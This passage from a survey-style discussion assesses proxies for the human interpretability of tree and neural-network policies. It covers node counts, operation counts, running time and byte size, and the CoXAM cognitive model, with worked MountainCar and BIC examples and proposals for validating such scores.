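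The results would also depend on who took part. In the study by Slack and colleagues, people recruited through Prolific worked out a tree's output correctly 77% of the time, in a task where guessing is right half the time. The computing staff and students in the animal survey were almost always right. The two studies used different trees, but some of the gap probably comes from the participants. A computed score is easy to reproduce because it is the same whoever reads the tree, but for that reason a single score can't predict the accuracy of both groups.

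### Counting nodes

The simplest substitute for participants is the number of nodes in the tree. Kohler and colleagues object that one prediction uses only the nodes on one path. A balanced tree with 15 tests uses four of them for every prediction, while a decision list with 15 tests can use from one to 15. If the list's first test determines the action in 90% of the states the agent visits, the average is at most 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 15 = 2.4 tests. The list is then usually quicker to use than the tree, even though both have the same node count.

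Researchers also use node counts to decide how far to simplify a policy. In *Mental Model Alignment* (2025), Wan, Liu and colleagues pruned behaviour trees, which arrange an agent's subtasks and backup plans in a hierarchy. They used depth and node count to measure cognitive load. Ten participants then answered questions about the policies and filled in a questionnaire on mental effort. Participants got 85% right with the pruned behaviour trees and 70% with decision trees, and reported less effort with the behaviour trees. But the two kinds of tree differed in much more than size, so this doesn't show that the counts predict effort.

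The best count may also vary between data sets. Slack and colleagues describe an experiment by Lage and others that used people's responses to guide the search for a readable tree. The search favoured trees with few nodes on some data sets and trees with short paths on others.

### Counting operations

Slack and colleagues counted the operations a computer performs when it runs a model on one input. In their example tree, an input that ends at depth 5 takes 17 operations, and one that ends at depth 10 takes 32. At each test, the program looks up a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf, and makes the comparison. It does one more lookup and check at the leaf, so a path with d tests takes 3d + 2 operations.

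For trees, the count therefore contains the same information as path length. It could add information only in comparisons with models that have no path, such as formulas and neural networks.

To test the count, the researchers gave each of 1,000 people a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. They had trained the models on invented data with two, three or five unnamed features. The tree was a flowchart, and the other two models were worksheets with blanks for every multiplication and sum. Participants ran the model on one input and then said what it would output after a small change to that input, this time without blanks to fill in. The researchers analysed the 930 people who passed a simple addition question and said they had really tried:

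| Model | Right on the first input | Right after the change | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77.1% | 77.3% | 63.9% |
| Logistic regression | 63.7% | 62.3% | 45.7% |
| Neural network | 59.8% | 53.7% | 36.2% |

The tree did significantly better than both other models in every column. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people would take longer and be less accurate when the operation count was higher. People did take longer, but accuracy clearly fell only for trees. The other two models showed no clear trend, perhaps because their counts covered a narrower range or because some people hadn't understood the worksheets. Slack and colleagues mention the fall in accuracy in their abstract without saying that it was clear only for trees.

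The paper presents these relationships as graphs, with no correlation or regression coefficient, so readers can't work out how many seconds or mistakes ten extra operations would add. The operation counts for logistic regression and neural networks also didn't overlap. Testing whether the count works as a common measure of difficulty would require comparing how hard people find a logistic regression formula and a neural network with equal counts.

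People consistently failed on the largest networks, and some spent more than 30 minutes on one network. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than 100 operations. A tree would need a path of 33 tests to exceed that. But only networks had such high counts in the experiment, so the limit might not apply to trees.

In a shorter workshop version, Slack and colleagues write that their metric could make it possible to judge other kinds of model without a user study. That seems premature, given the results for the two kinds of model they tested besides trees.

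### Timing a program instead of a reader

Running time is another possible substitute, but it depends on the software as well as the policy. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, trees with 64 tests took an average of 236 microseconds to choose an action in a standard machine-learning library, and 79 microseconds after being converted to Python programs. The conversion also merged some redundant branches, but a threefold difference probably comes mostly from the software.

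Kohler and colleagues first rewrite every policy in the same plain style, a step they call unfolding. An unfolded program does one calculation at a time, without loops or operations that process a whole list of numbers at once. They then measure the average time the program takes to choose an action, which stands for the effort of following one decision, and its size in bytes, which stands for the effort of reading the whole policy. These measures correspond to Lipton's two senses of simulatability.

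#### One decision in MountainCar

Their example is MountainCar, in which a weak engine has to get a car out of a valley by rocking it back and forth. The state consists of the car's position p and velocity v. The unfolded linear policy calculates three scores and takes the action with the highest:

- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- do nothing: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

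If p is −0.5 and v is 0.02, the scores are about −0.526, −0.076 and 0.600, so the policy pushes right. Computing the scores takes six multiplications and six additions or subtractions, and finding the highest takes two comparisons. A decision tree of depth three would take at most three comparisons and no arithmetic.

If the car is moving left at the same speed, v is −0.02 and "push left" wins with 0.707. In both cases, the policy pushes the car in the direction it is already moving. A person might notice this after a few examples and stop calculating, but the program takes the same 14 steps every time.

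#### Forty thousand policies

Kohler and colleagues used 16 tasks: eight simple control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games. To imitate existing neural networks, they trained 15 types of policy: a linear formula, five sizes of ordinary tree, five sizes of oblique tree (which can test a combination of features) and four sizes of small neural network.

Trees scored as easier to follow than neural networks when measured by running time. But a network could score better on size in bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters, because the program for a tree has to include every branch.

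No type of policy offered the best balance of simplicity and reward on every task. A small neural network did best on LunarLander, and a tree did best on Pong. On LunarLander, the researchers could simplify the policy up to a point without losing reward. None of their policies solved Seaquest, a game whose state has 180 numbers. Across the tasks, the number of features in the state was the most important predictor of both scores.

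#### Validation without new participants

Kohler and colleagues checked their scores against earlier user studies instead of recruiting people to read these policies. The scores agreed with the conclusions that people find trees easier to understand than models built from equations, and that trees of different sizes aren't equally easy to understand. The second check depended on unfolding, because without it, policies of the same type had almost the same running time whatever their size.

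A score can easily agree with conclusions this broad. A node count also ranks a small tree ahead of a large one, and an operation count ranks a short path through a tree ahead of a network. The agreement therefore can't show which score is best, or whether a tree that runs twice as fast is twice as easy for a person or only slightly easier.

The result for size in bytes has even less support from human data. It agrees with Lipton's argument that a compact network could be more transparent than a deep tree, but Lipton didn't test this in an experiment. The researchers also found that software took less time to verify networks with better scores, but verification time doesn't measure how well people understand a network.

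### What the counts leave out

A computer multiplies 30.830 by 0.02 as quickly as 3 by 2, but most people need much longer for the first. Rounding the numbers in the MountainCar policy would hardly change its running time, but it would make the program a little smaller, so the size in bytes captures some of the benefit to people.

If size in bytes is the measure, meaningful names make a policy count as harder to read, although respondents in the animal survey judged trees with such names more comprehensible. For example, the program refers to the car's position as "s[0]", and writing "position" instead would take twice as many bytes.

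Running time can also be misleading. In Lage and colleagues' alien-themed experiments, people took longer when intermediate concepts had separate definitions. A program, however, may well run faster if it calculates a concept once and reuses the result instead of recalculating it each time.

None of these scores accounts for page layout, so a tidy drawing and a tangled drawing of the same program get the same score. The scores also leave out the effect of practice. Kohler and colleagues point out that an operator may have to read a policy repeatedly until the task is finished, so they also added up the running time over whole episodes. This didn't change their conclusions about simplicity and reward, but a person would probably get faster with repeated reading.

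### Simulating a reader

Rawshan and colleagues fitted a cognitive model, CoXAM, to their participants' answers. It simulates the reader, including forgetting and mistakes, using the strategies that students had described while thinking aloud.

When the tree is out of sight, the simulated reader works from memory. How easily it recalls a fact, such as a threshold, depends on

A = ln(Σⱼ tⱼ^(−0.5)) − m + ε,

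where tⱼ is the time since the fact's j-th use, m counts how far the fact differs from what the reader is looking for, and ε is random noise. The reader recalls the fact with the highest A, provided that A is above a personal limit. Suppose a reader used one threshold 25 and 100 seconds ago. Ignoring noise and mismatches, A is ln(0.2 + 0.1), or about −1.2. For a threshold used only once, 100 seconds ago, it is about −2.3. A reader with a limit of −2 would remember the first threshold and forget the second.

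The model then works out how clear the decision is. For a tree, the evidence e is the sum of the distances between the input's values and the thresholds along the path. The probability of choosing the answer that the evidence favours is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ae/ν²)),

where a is the reader's effort and ν is the noise in their thinking. With a and ν both equal to 1, P is 73% when e is 0.5 and 95% when e is 1.5. The model also predicts a quicker decision in the second case. Comparing 14 with 11 is therefore easier for this reader than comparing 11.1 with 11, while an operation count treats the two comparisons as equal.

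Finally, the simulated reader chooses a strategy by weighing the probability of a correct answer against the time it takes:

V = P(correct) − γT.

A reader with a high γ accepts more mistakes to finish sooner. A small neural network, trained beforehand on other data sets, makes this choice.

#### How well it fits

For the prediction task, Rawshan and colleagues fitted the recall limit, noise and impatience to each participant's 40 answers. They then simulated answers and compared the average simulated accuracy with the participants' average accuracy in 12 conditions. The correlation was 0.91 and the typical error was 1.8 percentage points. For the task of changing the network's output, the correlation was 0.72 and the typical error was about 5.5 points.

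The model fits closely, but the researchers tested it against the same people whose answers they had used to adjust it. The close fit shows that the model can describe these participants, but doesn't show that it could have predicted the results before anyone took part.

The model also predicts averages much better than single answers. For the wine tree, its fit to individual answers implies that it assigned the participant's actual answer a probability of about 62% on average (a geometric mean), compared with 50% for a coin toss.

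A much simpler model assumes that people give the tree's answer apart from random slips. The researchers compared the two with the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = 2L + k·ln(n),

where L measures how badly the model fits, k is the number of adjusted values and n is the number of answers. Lower is better. CoXAM won for the wine tree, by 48.8 to 57.3, but lost for the mushroom tree, by 52.5 to 47.1.

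In the task of changing the output, the BIC scores reported for CoXAM equal 2L, with no penalty for its three adjusted values. The baseline assumes that people pick attributes according to their importance to the network. With the penalty of 3·ln(40), or 11.1, CoXAM would score 82.3 on the wine tree, compared with 84.2 for the baseline, and 102.7 on the mushroom tree, compared with 100.4. This penalty may be slightly too large, because one of the three values mainly affects how far people move an attribute, not which attribute they pick.

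Rawshan and colleagues recommend using CoXAM before a study to form hypotheses and spot likely misreadings. They say researchers still have to check the results with real users.

They also discuss using a language model as the simulated reader. They argue that it might reproduce people's answers, but the explanations it generates may not reflect how it reached those answers, and researchers can't directly control its reasoning as they can with explicit functions. They didn't test a language model against their participants. A model that traced every path correctly would be of little use because it wouldn't make the mistakes that people make.

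### What a substitute has to predict

Slack and colleagues cite Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument that researchers should test a proxy on people before relying on it. A convincing test would use trees and participants that played no part in building the score. For example, an experimenter could measure how long people take on half the trees, fit the line T = a + b·d, and use it to predict their times on the other half. A more complicated score, such as running time, would be worth using only if it predicted those times better than path length.

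A test of whether a score can replace participants should include trees of similar difficulty. People can spend half an hour on a neural network and half a minute on a tree, so in a sample with both, almost any score that separates the two will correlate strongly with response time. A researcher choosing between two trees of depth five needs to know whether people read the tree with the better score faster and more accurately, and by how much. If the researcher wants to compare trees with tables or formulas, the score also has to predict differences between formats.

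A good substitute would also predict which states people get wrong. Node, operation and byte counts can't do this for states that follow the same path, because those states all get the same score. CoXAM at least makes such predictions, because its evidence depends on how close each value is to the threshold.

A count could pass all these tests and still be useless for predicting trust. The sound driving tree described earlier and its faulty copy, which moves left into an occupied lane, have the same number of nodes and bytes and need the same operations.
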